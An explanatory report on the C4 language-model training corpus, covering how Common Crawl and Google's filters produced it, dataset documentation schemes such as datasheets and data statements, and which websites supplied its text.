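# Dataset documentation for language-model training corpora: datasheets and the sources of C4

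## What is C4, and how was it made?

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of text from about 365 million English web pages, assembled by Google engineers in 2019. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from collections like this, which are too big for anyone to read. Dataset documentation describes where the text in a collection came from, who wrote it, and what its makers removed. The public has little such documentation for most models. C4 is a partial exception, and anyone with enough disk space can examine it because other researchers later put a full copy online.

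### Pretraining and its units

Developers train a language model in roughly two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the correct continuation. The second phase, post-training, trains the model to follow instructions. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) calls the product of pretraining "essentially a massive token prediction machine" that will continue whatever sequence a user gives it.

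Developers want a model to make many predictions during training, partly because each one teaches it very little. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), the Google paper that introduced C4, gives another reason for using so much text, which is that a larger model trained on a larger dataset often performs better. People cannot write, label or even review that much text by hand, so developers turn to the web.

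They measure the result in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In this field, a document is the text of one web page, however short. C4's documents average around 430 tokens, about a page of print. A domain is a website's registered name, such as nytimes.com, and may supply one document or many thousands.

### What Common Crawl collects

Google built C4 from existing web data collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only search-engine firms then had. Common Crawl says its archive holds more than 10 petabytes (ten million gigabytes), and it publishes a new crawl of over two billion pages about once a month.

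Common Crawl's crawler cannot fetch everything, so it ranks domains by a measure called harmonic centrality. A domain gets 1 point for each other domain that links to it directly, 1/2 for each domain that reaches it in two links, 1/3 for each that reaches it in three, and so on. The main crawl engineer told Baack that Common Crawl prefers this measure because it resists spam better than the alternatives. The score determines which domains are included and how many pages the crawler takes from each. Pages that the crawler has not fetched recently, or ever, get extra points, and the threshold for inclusion shifts until the crawl reaches its size limit.

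The result is a poor statistical sample of the web. It tends to leave out pages that few others link to, which Baack argues disadvantages communities with little presence online. Common Crawl also collects only some of the pages on each site and obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers to keep away. Facebook blocks most of its pages this way. The crawler works from the United States, so a site with several language versions may well send it the English one. The engineer called the archive "very, very small" compared with the number of known web addresses. Common Crawl's director called the web "practically infinite", and nobody can say how well the archive represents it because nobody has measured the whole web.

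In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), all at the Common Crawl Foundation, measured what share of the domains in one crawl reappears in later ones, using crawls from 2020 to 2025. If the crawler drew evenly from a single changing population, that share would shrink toward zero as the gap between crawls grew. In their fitted model, it levels off at about 40 percent. They interpret this as a core of well-linked domains that the crawler fetches every time, plus others that appear in some crawls but not in others. This selection affects every corpus made from Common Crawl, because filtering cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched.

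### From 2.5 billion pages to 365 million

C4 comes from one monthly crawl. According to Common Crawl's *April 2019 crawl archive now available* (2019), the crawler captured 2.5 billion pages between 18 and 26 April, 750 million of them at addresses new to the archive. It found the new addresses through site maps and news feeds, a search up to three links deep from the homepages of the 60 million top-ranked hosts and domains, and a random sample of a billion links from the March crawl. That month it also resumed sending web servers a request for English content, so the crawl already favored English before Google filtered it.

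Raffel and colleagues built C4 from the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from each web page. They reported that most of this text was menus, error messages and duplicated boilerplate rather than natural language. They filtered it with a handful of rules, none of which required judging what a page is worth.

The team filtered for English because most of the tasks they cared about were in English. They used a program called langdetect, which estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, and kept only pages that scored at least 0.99 for English.

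The software then kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It dropped any page with fewer than five sentences. The Allen Institute for AI's *Dataset Card for C4* includes an advertisement for a beginners' barbecue class in Missoula, captured on 25 April 2019, whose headline survived because it ended with an exclamation mark. The filter would have removed a headline without closing punctuation, as well as table cells, most ingredient lists and much verse.

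Other rules removed any page containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a layout, and any page with a curly bracket, on the assumption that it contained programming code. Many pages carried a warning to switch on Javascript, so the software deleted every line containing that word, presumably including lines from people writing about Javascript.

The software removed duplicate passages rather than whole pages. Wherever the same three consecutive sentences occurred more than once in the corpus, it kept one copy and discarded the rest. If fifty sites had reprinted a press release, only one copy would remain, and any later count by domain would include it only under the site whose copy was kept.

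The last rule removed any page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". This disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities. Engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock had compiled the list, which has over 400 entries, for the much smaller task of filtering autocomplete suggestions in a search box.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an outside examination of C4, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released the corpus at three stages of filtering and counted the contents of each, which made the size of each cut public. The shares in the last column are calculated from their counts.

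| Version | Documents | Tokens | Compressed size | Removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, otherwise unfiltered | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB | – |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB | 64% of documents, 86% of tokens |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB | 8% of documents, 21% of tokens |

More than half of the crawl's 2.5 billion pages were already gone by the first row, which lists 1.1 billion. About one in seven of the captured pages remained at the end, usually in shortened form.

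The blocklist removed eight percent of documents, but those documents held a fifth of the text remaining at that stage. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of the documents that stayed. This is probably because a longer page has more chances of containing a word on the list, so the rule filters partly by length as well as by obscenity.

One source gives C4's size as 305 gigabytes and another as about 750. Both are correct, and the smaller figure is for compressed files. Uncompressed, the files in the dataset card total about 829 gigabytes, including the web address and capture time attached to every document.

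### Why Google published a recipe

Raffel and eight other engineers were working on a language model called T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer). They needed text to train it on, and they wanted to measure how much the quality and quantity of that text mattered. Existing collections were private, too narrow or, in their view, too lightly filtered. Their paper announces the release of C4 through TensorFlow Datasets, a Google software library, but the public received only the code for making C4, which each user had to run on Common Crawl's files.

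The explanation comes from researcher Will Orr's July 2022 interview with one of C4's creators. According to Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the team wanted a corpus that outsiders could use, so they chose Common Crawl over Google's own, better-controlled copy of the web. Google's lawyers then forbade the team to release even the filtered text, but allowed them to release the code. The company also would not let the engineers publish their own blocklist, and they were not eager to write one. None of the nine team members was "the dataset person", and using a list that others had already published meant they did not have to decide what was acceptable on the web. The creator called the result "haphazardly stitched together".

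This is one unnamed person's memory, three years after the event, but it fits what others found. Dodge and colleagues also say that Google supplied scripts, and they add that running them costs thousands of dollars, which made the corpus too expensive for many people who might have wanted to check it.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle where several of Dodge's team worked, paid that cost, ran Google's code and put the output online for free download. It now offers five variants, including a 14-terabyte multilingual one and a small one restricted to text resembling news. When later researchers or journalists report what is "in C4", they generally mean this rebuilt copy.

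T5 was the first model to use C4, in sizes up to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's researchers also pretrained the Switch Transformer on it, according to *Switch Transformers* (2021), and Orr reports that C4 made up 12.5 percent of the training text for LaMDA, a later Google model. The first LLaMA, from Meta, drew 15 percent of its training mix from C4 and another 67 percent from Common Crawl text that Meta had filtered separately. *LLaMA* (2023) explains that experiments had shown that mixing differently filtered versions of Common Crawl improved performance. The number of tokens in a corpus depends on the software that splits the text. Meta's proportions imply that C4 came to roughly 200 billion tokens with LLaMA's software, while Dodge and colleagues counted 156 billion with a different tool.

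Developers of other models also used C4. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. Most of their developers used a version that someone else had filtered and published, and C4 was among the most popular.

### 365 million documents, 15 million websites

C4 contains 365 million documents, one for each web address, as Dodge and colleagues report in a table. In their introduction, however, they mistakenly write that its text comes from "more than 365 million domains".

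C4 contains far fewer websites than documents. In 2023 *The Washington Post* wanted to show its readers which websites were used to train chatbots, and the Allen Institute's researchers extracted the complete list of 15.7 million domains for it. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart* explains that the journalists then merged mobile and single-language versions of the same site. They reported about 15 million websites, an average of some two dozen documents per site. A reader who takes 365 million as the number of websites will assume that hardly any site appears twice, and will see little point in asking which sites dominate the corpus.

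### How newer corpora differ

C4 was built from a single month's crawl with a page of rules, which is no longer enough to make a competitive corpus. The web portion of the *K2-V2* (2025) corpus draws on 99 Common Crawl snapshots and holds about 6.4 billion documents. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as C4 contains.

The methods have changed as much as the size. JoyAI's developers fine-tuned existing language models to judge which pages to keep. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is another Allen Institute project, and all its data is public. Its developers sort web pages into 24 topics and grade them for quality, then train many small models on different mixtures to find the best proportions. In one example, they discard the bottom 40 percent of a topic by quality and repeat the top 5 percent seven times. They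 also add scientific papers extracted from PDF files. In a later stage of training, on 100 billion tokens, more than half of the text is synthetic, much of it written by other models. A ranking of websites by size describes C4 fairly well, but it would mislead here unless it also recorded the repeats, and it would omit text that never came from a website.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with long enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on raw text than on text from any of five filters. The experiments used samples of at most 10 billion tokens from a pool made from every Common Crawl release before 2023, so the result may not hold for corpora a thousand times larger. The paper measured how well each model predicted text from three reference collections, including the English part of C4.

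## What does a datasheet ask, and which answers can scraped web text give?

A prospective user can learn from Google's published recipe how C4's makers filtered the web, but not who wrote the text or whether the writers agreed to its use. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a standard list of such questions. The idea came from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The researchers circulated a draft in March 2018, a year before the crawl behind C4, and published the final version in 2021.

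### Fifty questions in seven groups

Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to prompt dataset creators to think about their assumptions and possible harms, and to give users enough information to judge whether a dataset suits their task. For the creators' benefit, they advise reading the questions on composition and collection before gathering any data. They also oppose automating the answers, because creators could then fill in a datasheet without thinking about the questions.

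| Group | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | "For what purpose was the dataset created?" "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" |
| Composition | "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" |
| Collection process | "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | "Is the software that was used to preprocess/clean/label the data available?" |
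| Uses | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" |
| Distribution | "When will the dataset be distributed?" |
| Maintenance | "Is there an erratum?" |

The full list has fifty questions, plus a space for comments in each group. Nine apply only to data that relates to people. Gebru and colleagues include any text that people wrote in this category, so all nine apply to a web corpus.

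Gebru and colleagues spent about two years revising the list of questions. They tried it on two existing datasets, one of face photographs and one of texts sorted by sentiment, and then gave it to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip a section headed "Legal and Ethical Considerations", so the researchers moved its questions into the other groups. After lawyers reviewed the draft, the researchers replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with factual ones, which a maker can answer without giving a legal opinion.

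The comparison with electronics is weaker for scraped text. A manufacturer designs a capacitor and can test it on a bench, but someone who downloads a crawl has written none of the text and read almost none of it. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that finding social bias in a dataset often requires demographic labels that its makers do not have, and that nobody can foresee every use. They advise makers to answer as many questions as they can, since a partial datasheet is better than none.

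Some documentation formats are shorter than a datasheet. The Data Nutrition Project added some of the datasheet questions to the 2020 edition of its Dataset Nutrition Label. Google released a "data card" with the image collection Open Images. Gebru and colleagues describe the card as a lightweight datasheet, and *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) discusses the format. These summaries are quicker to read, but someone still has to find the facts that go into them.

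### Who is speaking

Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* introduced a form for documenting language data in the same year as the first datasheet draft. Unlike a datasheet, which covers funding, licensing and upkeep, a data statement is mostly about people. It gives the number of speakers (a term that includes writers) and their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. It gives similar details for the annotators who labeled the text. It also records the variety of language, which can be as specific as English as spoken in Palo Alto, along with when and where people produced the text and for what audience.

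Linguists have found that people's grammar and word choice vary with their background, which is the reason for this detail. Bender and Friedman cite studies in which language software worked better for speakers who resembled those in its training data. They also cite a 2017 finding by Speer that a sentiment-scoring program rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than others with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" had appeared near negative words in its training text. A developer who had a description of the speakers could at least anticipate such failures.

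Bender and Friedman concede that for text from the web "precise demographic information may be unavailable", and they advise writers to say so. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) make this a rule in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, the third version of the scheme. Writers should complete the document even when information is missing, and list what is missing.

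Even a full data statement can mislead if its answers are averages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined XTREMESPEECH, a dataset that covers four countries and four languages and whose documentation the paper considers exemplary. The labels for the Kenyan part had a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures agreement between labelers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The statement described the collection as a whole, so a reader interested in Kenya would not have learned of the low agreement from it. C4 has text from about 15 million websites, so a single answer about its writers would leave out far more variation.

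### A short datasheet for C4

C4's makers did not have to fill in a datasheet, but later work makes it possible to draft one. The table below rewords a selection of the datasheet questions.

| Question | Answer for C4 | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it, and why? | Google engineers, to train T5 and to measure how much the choice of text mattered | Exact |
| How large is it? | 365 million documents, 156 billion tokens | Exact |
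| When did the crawler collect it? | 18 to 26 April 2019 | Exact |
| What did the makers remove, and is the software public? | Pages and lines that failed the published rules; yes | Exact |
| What license applies? | ODC-By 1.0 for the collection | Exact for the collection, unknown for most pages |
| When did people write the text? | Mostly between 2011 and 2019 | Estimate |
| Which countries does it come from? | About half the pages sat on servers in the United States | Estimate |
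| Who wrote it? | Unknown for nearly all pages | None |
| Did the writers consent? | Nobody asked them | None |

The exact answers come from counting files or reading code, and both methods are as reliable for 365 million documents as for ten. The license is a mixed case. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on a later Allen Institute corpus that contains all of C4, lists the license as ODC-By, an open license for databases. It applies to the collection, and each page's author keeps any copyright they already had.

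Web pages seldom carry a reliable date or place of writing, so Dodge and colleagues estimated both from other evidence. For the date, they took a million random addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, first recorded each one. By that measure, 92 percent of the text dates from 2011 to 2019. The estimated date can be too late, because the Archive sometimes finds a page months after it went up, or too early, because the owner of an old page may have rewritten it just before the crawl. The Archive also had no record of about 35 percent of C4's addresses.

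To estimate which countries C4's text came from, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* located the servers behind 175,000 random addresses and found 51.3 percent in the United States. India, with the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent. Those figures surely understate how much Indians and Nigerians contributed, since a newspaper in Lagos that rents a server in Virginia counts as American. Nobody knows by how much, because correcting the figures would require knowing which country each page actually came from.

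The last two rows are blank for a different reason. Common Crawl saved pages, but nobody recorded who wrote them. C4's filters then removed some of the evidence of authorship. They would have deleted the line "By Jane Smith", for example, because it does not end in a punctuation mark. Many people who post anonymously also do so on purpose. Dodge and colleagues considered inferring writers' identities from the text but rejected this as infeasible and ethically questionable.

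Nobody asked C4's writers for consent, and we don't know how many would have agreed. Common Crawl obeys site owners' robots.txt files, but *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic websites, states explicitly that such compliance does not establish an author's consent. One reason is that the site owner and the author are often different people. For example, someone who answers a question on a forum has no control over the forum's robots.txt.

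### Documentation debt

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) treated blanks like these as a reason to build smaller corpora. They warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They argued that internet text overrepresents dominant viewpoints and contains biases that can hurt marginalized people. Developers who do not know what their corpus contains cannot tell which of those biases a model is likely to pick up, and anyone the model harms has little hope of tracing the cause. They therefore recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and "only creating datasets as large as can be sufficiently documented".

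Bender and Friedman suggested adding data statements to older datasets. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, tested the idea on BookCorpus, a collection of free e-books from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT had assembled it by 2015 and described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics. It later helped train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models.

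The creators had stopped distributing the files, and Bandy and Vincent obtained them through a security hole in the creators' website, which they reported. They went through every datasheet question and found a good deal that users of BookCorpus had not known:

- Of the 11,038 books, at most 7,185 were different books. Some appeared in several genre folders, and six were there five times.
- Although the creators said they had kept only books of more than 20,000 words, 655 files were shorter than that and 98 were empty.
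- Romance made up 26 percent of the collection, against 16 percent of all the books listed on Smashwords in 2021.
- Hundreds of books carried notices forbidding redistribution. One sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to go and buy a copy occurred 788 times.

Other answers could not be recovered. Bandy and Vincent wrote "Unknown" for when the creators collected the books, which of them did the work, and whether they had kept the raw files. They could only estimate the number of authors, by assuming the same ratio of authors to free books as on Smashwords in 2021. Their published estimate is 3,490, but the formula mistakenly uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The corrected estimate is about 3,208.

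So a late datasheet can be well worth having, though this one arrived after all those models had been trained. BookCorpus is also a poor test of the argument about size, because it has just under a billion words and C4 has more than 150 times as much text. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024), which required knowing who had written the text in training data, found web-scale collections expensive and difficult to document retroactively. It adds that much documentation is missing because many developers choose not to release information about their data. Outsiders cannot fill those gaps.

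I don't think the size of a corpus determines whether anyone can answer a datasheet's questions about people. A scrape of a hundred anonymous web pages would leave the same blanks as C4 does. Whether anyone can name the authors depends on what the collector recorded at the time, and later effort cannot make up for a missing record. Size matters more for questions that require reading and judgment, such as whether a corpus contains offensive or confidential text. Those can be partly answered with search tools and samples.

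### Datasheets from the makers themselves

A corpus's makers should be able to answer a datasheet's questions better than outsiders can. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, made the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of text from 22 sources. In *The Pile* (2021), they argued for documenting questionable material rather than deleting it, on the grounds that what counts as appropriate depends on the use. A year after the release, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao answered the questions in *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), often separately for each source.

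The Pile's creators give precise counts in their datasheet, including the 196,640 volumes in Books3, a set of books that they say is almost entirely under copyright. But for each of the 22 sources, they had "no idea how representative it is" of the wider body of text it came from. They had notified none of the people concerned, and they expected the Pile to contain sensitive personal data but did not know how much.

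Some of the other answers suggest that nobody checked the form closely. Two entries give the date of collection as "[date]", an unfilled placeholder. The writers state that they collected everything before 1 September 2020, but the dataset's Hacker News posts run to about 20 September. They answered "Not applicable" to the question of whether a reader could identify individuals from the data, although one of the 22 sources consists of emails between Enron employees.

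*Dolma* (2024) includes a datasheet that is most detailed on processing. For most of the filters on web text, it gives the share that each one removed or marked for removal, such as 61.69 percent of web pages by size for the language filter. The answers about people are much less detailed. Authorship is unavailable "in the vast majority of cases". The project did not collect consent, "following practices established in similar efforts", but it offers a form for people who want their information removed. The datasheet also keeps a question about compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a type of question that Gebru and colleagues had dropped. *Dolma* answers by listing precautions and does not state whether the dataset complies.

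Dataset creators can fill in more of the datasheet by choosing different text. For *Common Corpus* (2025), Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues gathered about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, largely from libraries, governments, scientific publishers and code repositories. Each document comes with its license and language, and the great majority have a source address. This is close to what Bender, Gebru and colleagues had recommended, and it shows that a corpus can be more than ten times the size of C4 and still have a record for each document. An open license is a permission that someone can look up, though it does not prove that the author had language models in mind.

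This approach narrows the choice of text. Langlais and colleagues compared their corpus with the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and found that less than 2 percent of the pages overlapped. They consider two trillion tokens enough only for small models, and note that recent models with published figures trained on 14 to 36 trillion. They would like to add openly licensed web pages, but software has trouble telling whether a Creative Commons logo on a blog applies to the whole page or only to a single photograph.

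### Three views of a web corpus

For corpora that come from a general crawl, Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting three things that an investigator can measure.

**Metadata** covers the facts attached to each document, especially its web address. Anyone can use the addresses to work out how much text each domain supplied. The estimates of date and country also start from the addresses.

Documenting the **included text** means examining the words themselves. Dodge and colleagues checked C4 for machine-generated text, social bias and benchmark contamination, which occurs when a corpus contains the questions or answers of tests that developers later use to grade models. To measure contamination, they searched C4 for the reference answers to several tests of text generation, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They found between 1.87 and 24.88 percent of the answers, depending on the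 test. A model trained on C4 could score well on those items by copying the answers.

**Excluded text** is the text the filters removed, and here the scheme covers more than a datasheet does. Gebru and colleagues ask makers to describe their cleaning, but "we removed every page containing a word on this list" would be a complete answer. Their question about missing information explicitly leaves out anything removed on purpose. A maker could therefore answer all fifty questions honestly without finding out whose writing a filter had removed.

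Seeing what filtering removed requires a copy of the corpus from before it was filtered. Dodge and colleagues could make the comparison because Common Crawl still had the April 2019 pages and Google had released its code. They released the less filtered versions and opened a public forum where people could report problems. Dolma's makers lacked the space to save their web text before the language filter, and they do not offer their raw data for download. RefinedGAW's makers released only web addresses and descriptive data, because the law on republishing full texts in the EU is unsettled. Anyone who wants to check their work has to fetch the pages again, and some will have changed.

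## Which websites supplied C4's text?

Google's patent search site was the largest source of C4's text, supplying about 0.46 percent of its tokens. The thousand largest domains together supplied about 8 percent, and about 15 million other sites supplied the rest.

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues calculated such totals for the largest sites, and in April 2023 *The Washington Post* published a searchable ranking of all the sites. The top of that ranking describes C4 poorly, though many people have since treated it as a description of C4, or even of ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a different collection, which it has not disclosed.

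### Patents, Wikipedia and the news

Dodge and colleagues ranked websites by how many tokens each supplied to C4. The largest source was patents.google.com, followed by English Wikipedia. Another patent site, patents.com, was in the top ten. The 25 largest sources also included news organizations such as *The New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, open-access research publishers such as PLOS and Frontiers, and Scribd, where users upload documents.

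Few of these were among the 25 most visited websites, according to Alexa, an Amazon company that ranked sites by traffic. Baack reports that the crawler favors sites that many others link to and that Facebook blocks it, which explains part of the gap. C4's filters probably explain some of the rest. People visit many popular sites to search, shop or watch videos, and those pages contain few full sentences.

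Patents come first largely because they are long. An earlier draft of the same research, *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (2021), counts the patents from each country's patent office, about 90,700 in total. They make up only 0.025 percent of C4's documents but 0.46 percent of its tokens, so the average patent must be nearly 8,000 tokens long, about 18 times as long as the average C4 document.

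A ranking by pages therefore puts a different site first. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten training corpora, found that nytimes.com supplied the most pages to C4, with less than 0.05 percent of the total. The study also lists patents.google.com, which it ranks first by tokens, at less than 0.05 percent. That figure fits the site's share of pages, but its share of tokens is about ten times as large.

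US military websites supplied about 0.02 percent of C4's tokens, although Dodge and colleagues mention "a significant amount of text" from patents and such sites in their abstract. They counted 33,874,654 tokens on 58,394 pages from sites ending in .mil. British military sites added another 1.2 million. The website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supplied slightly more than the .mil sites, with 36 million tokens according to CryptoSlate's *Top AI dataset pulls data from BitcoinTalk, Steemit, and U.S. SEC*.

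### English that nobody wrote

Many patent offices require applications in the national language, so a patent filed in Tokyo is normally in Japanese. When Google has no English version of a patent, it machine-translates the text and publishes the result on patents.google.com. C4's language filter checked only whether a page looked like English, so these translations passed.

About 78 percent of the patents in C4 came from the US office. Roughly 9,600, or just over 10 percent, came from offices that require a language other than English, led by Japan, China and South Korea. Dodge and colleagues treat this as the maximum number of translated patents from those offices, because applicants can also submit their own translations. The count leaves out the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization, which accept several languages. If the 9,600 patents are about as long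 as the others, they make up roughly 0.05 percent of C4, about as much as *The Guardian* supplied.

Older patents existed only on paper. Character-recognition software turned scans of them into text, sometimes misspelling or missing words. Some older foreign patents were then machine-translated.

Scanning and machine translation make it hard to attribute a bias in C4's patent text to an author. For example, a patent attorney might describe an engineer's pump in Japanese without mentioning anyone's sex, and a translation program might later write that the operator should wash "his" hands. A model trained on C4 could learn from that "his" as from any other, though neither the engineer nor the attorney chose it. Even patents written in English come largely from attorneys following legal conventions, so C4's largest source is better evidence about the style a model may pick up than about anyone's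 opinions.

Other sites generated text from templates. *What's In My Big Data?* found groups of nearly identical documents in C4, including pages from a reverse phone lookup site that differed mainly in the phone number. It also found pages that rearranged the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. A ranking of websites by token count gives this text the same weight as an essay of equal length.

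### Where and when people wrote the pages

Dodge and colleagues located the servers that hosted a sample of C4's pages. About half of the pages were on American servers. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, or about 1.7 percent of the whole sample.

The figures for some other countries with large English-speaking populations depend on very few pages. Based on the published percentages, the sample of 175,000 pages included about 90,000 from the United States and 3,000 from India, but only about 90 from the Philippines, 54 from Pakistan and 27 from Nigeria. One more Nigerian hosting company in the sample could have doubled Nigeria's figure.

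Large sites often keep copies in several countries so that visitors can load a nearby one. A researcher who looks up such a site from Seattle will tend to find an American copy, which probably inflates the American figure, as rented servers do. Dodge and colleagues also looked at country endings in web addresses. They found comparatively little text from some endings that belong to English-speaking countries outside the United States, while Russia's .ru made the top 25. This evidence is weak too, because a company in Manchester or Mumbai can register a .com address. C4 very likely leans toward American text, given that Common Crawl also works from the United States, but nobody knows how strongly.

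An estimated 92 percent of pages date from between 2011 and 2019, based on when the Internet Archive first recorded each address, but the estimate covers only the 65 percent of addresses that the Archive had. The true share could be anywhere from about 60 percent, if every missing page were older, to about 95 percent, if every missing page were from those years. A larger sample would not narrow that range. The estimate in the paper's earlier draft, which used 50,000 addresses instead of a million, was also 92 percent.

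The method also dates the web page rather than its text, so a patent from 1975 that Google put online in 2015 is dated 2015 at the earliest. The end date is much more certain, because Common Crawl finished collecting the pages in April 2019. C4 therefore contains nothing about the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The *Washington Post* investigation

The *Post*'s reporters initially wanted to sort C4's sources by hand. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gave them a list of the thousand largest domains, but these held only 8 percent of the tokens, as two of the reporters explained on Storybench. The reporters then asked for the complete list.

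Similarweb, a web traffic analysis company, had categories for about 10 million of the 15.7 million domains. Washington Post reporters reworked these categories, which they found too narrow. They could not categorize the remaining third of the domains, often because the sites had gone offline. The percentages by category therefore give little information about websites that disappeared between 2019 and 2023. In a public question-and-answer session, *We're Washington Post reporters who analyzed Google's C4 data set*, the reporters said the analysis took a few weeks, including time spent masking obscene and racist domain names in the searchable version.

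The *Post* ranked sites by token count. Several of the figures below come from people who used its search tool or reported on its results. Gizmodo listed the shares of the top four sites, and Tietze (2023), in *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, looked up several others, including Tietze's own site. A guide by metehanai, *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, gives the exact ranks of the partisan news sites. The last column converts the shares into tokens per million because small percentages are hard to read.

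| Rank | Website | Description | Tokens per million in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | patents.google.com | Patents | 4,600 |
| 2 | wikipedia.org | Encyclopedia | 1,900 |
| 3 | scribd.com | Documents uploaded by users | 700 |
| 4 | nytimes.com | Newspaper | 600 |
| 7 | theguardian.com | Newspaper | 500 |
| 11 | washingtonpost.com | Newspaper | 350 |
| 39 | sec.gov | US financial regulator | 230 |
| 65 | rt.com | Russian state-backed news | At most 230 |
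| 159 | breitbart.com | Far-right news | At most 230 |
| 190 | b-ok.org | Pirated e-books | At most 230 |
| 993 | vdare.com | White nationalist site | At most 80 |
| 106,649 | simonwillison.net | A programmer's blog | 1.2 |
| 718,385 | zettelkasten.de | Site about note-taking | 0.2 |

The limits follow from the ranking. A site in 65th place cannot have more tokens than the site in 39th, and VDARE, near the bottom of the top thousand, must have fewer than that group's average.

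**News and extremist sites.** The presence of RT, Breitbart and VDARE drew a lot of attention. *The Guardian*'s report, preserved as News Sniffer's *Fresh concerns raised over sources of training material for AI systems*, said that C4's cleanliness was "only skin deep". This is a fair comment on the filters, which looked for individual words and ignored who had published a page. Gizmodo was wrong to say that C4 "mostly relied on some heinous sources". RT, Breitbart and VDARE together supplied at most about 540 tokens per million, less than *The New York Times* alone. The white supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organizing harassment, supplied about 0.4 tokens per million, a third as much as the programmer's blog in the table.

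Of the twenty largest religious sites in C4, fourteen were Christian, two were Jewish and one was Muslim. This count of sites doesn't show how much of C4's religious text is Christian, or whether Google's filters made C4 more Christian than the English-language web.

The *Post* found more than 500,000 personal blogs in C4. They accounted for 3.8 percent of the tokens, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers reveal source of AI's unending pool of knowledge* (2023), but that percentage may cover only sites that the reporters could categorize. If it applies to the whole corpus, bloggers supplied about eight times as much text as Google Patents, though hardly any of their sites would rank near the top.

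Two of the top 100 sites carried copies of voter registration records, one for Colorado and one for Florida. The records were public, but few of the voters probably expected a company to train a language model on them. C4's filters kept only pages with at least five sentences, so these sites presumably used a template to turn each voter's details into sentences.

The site ranked 190th, b-ok.org, distributed pirated e-books until the US Justice Department seized it. The *Post* also found at least 27 other sites that the US government had identified as markets for piracy or counterfeit goods, according to a passage quoted by Copyhype (2023). A domain's total does not show whether its text came from books or from catalog pages describing them.

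A search of C4 for the © symbol returned about 200 million hits. If each hit is on a separate page, more than half of C4's documents carry the symbol. The hit count is a poor measure of how much of the corpus is under copyright, because most countries protect a text whether or not it carries a notice. A search for "swastika" returned 72,000 mentions, on at most one page in 5,000. This count does not separate neo-Nazi posts from history lessons or descriptions of Hindu temples.

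### How long the tail is

Simon Willison, a programmer, looked up his blog on the day the *Post*'s article appeared. It ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001 percent of C4 (Willison, 2023).

The blog is in the top 1 percent of sites in C4, with about 19 times the average of roughly 10,000 tokens per site. Even zettelkasten.de, which ranks 718,385th with 32,000 tokens, supplied about three times the average. Millions of lower-ranked sites must have contributed only one or a few pages each.

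About 105,000 sites rank between the top thousand and Willison's blog. Each has at least as many tokens as the blog, so together they hold at least 20 billion tokens, or about 13 percent of C4, compared with 8 percent for the top thousand.

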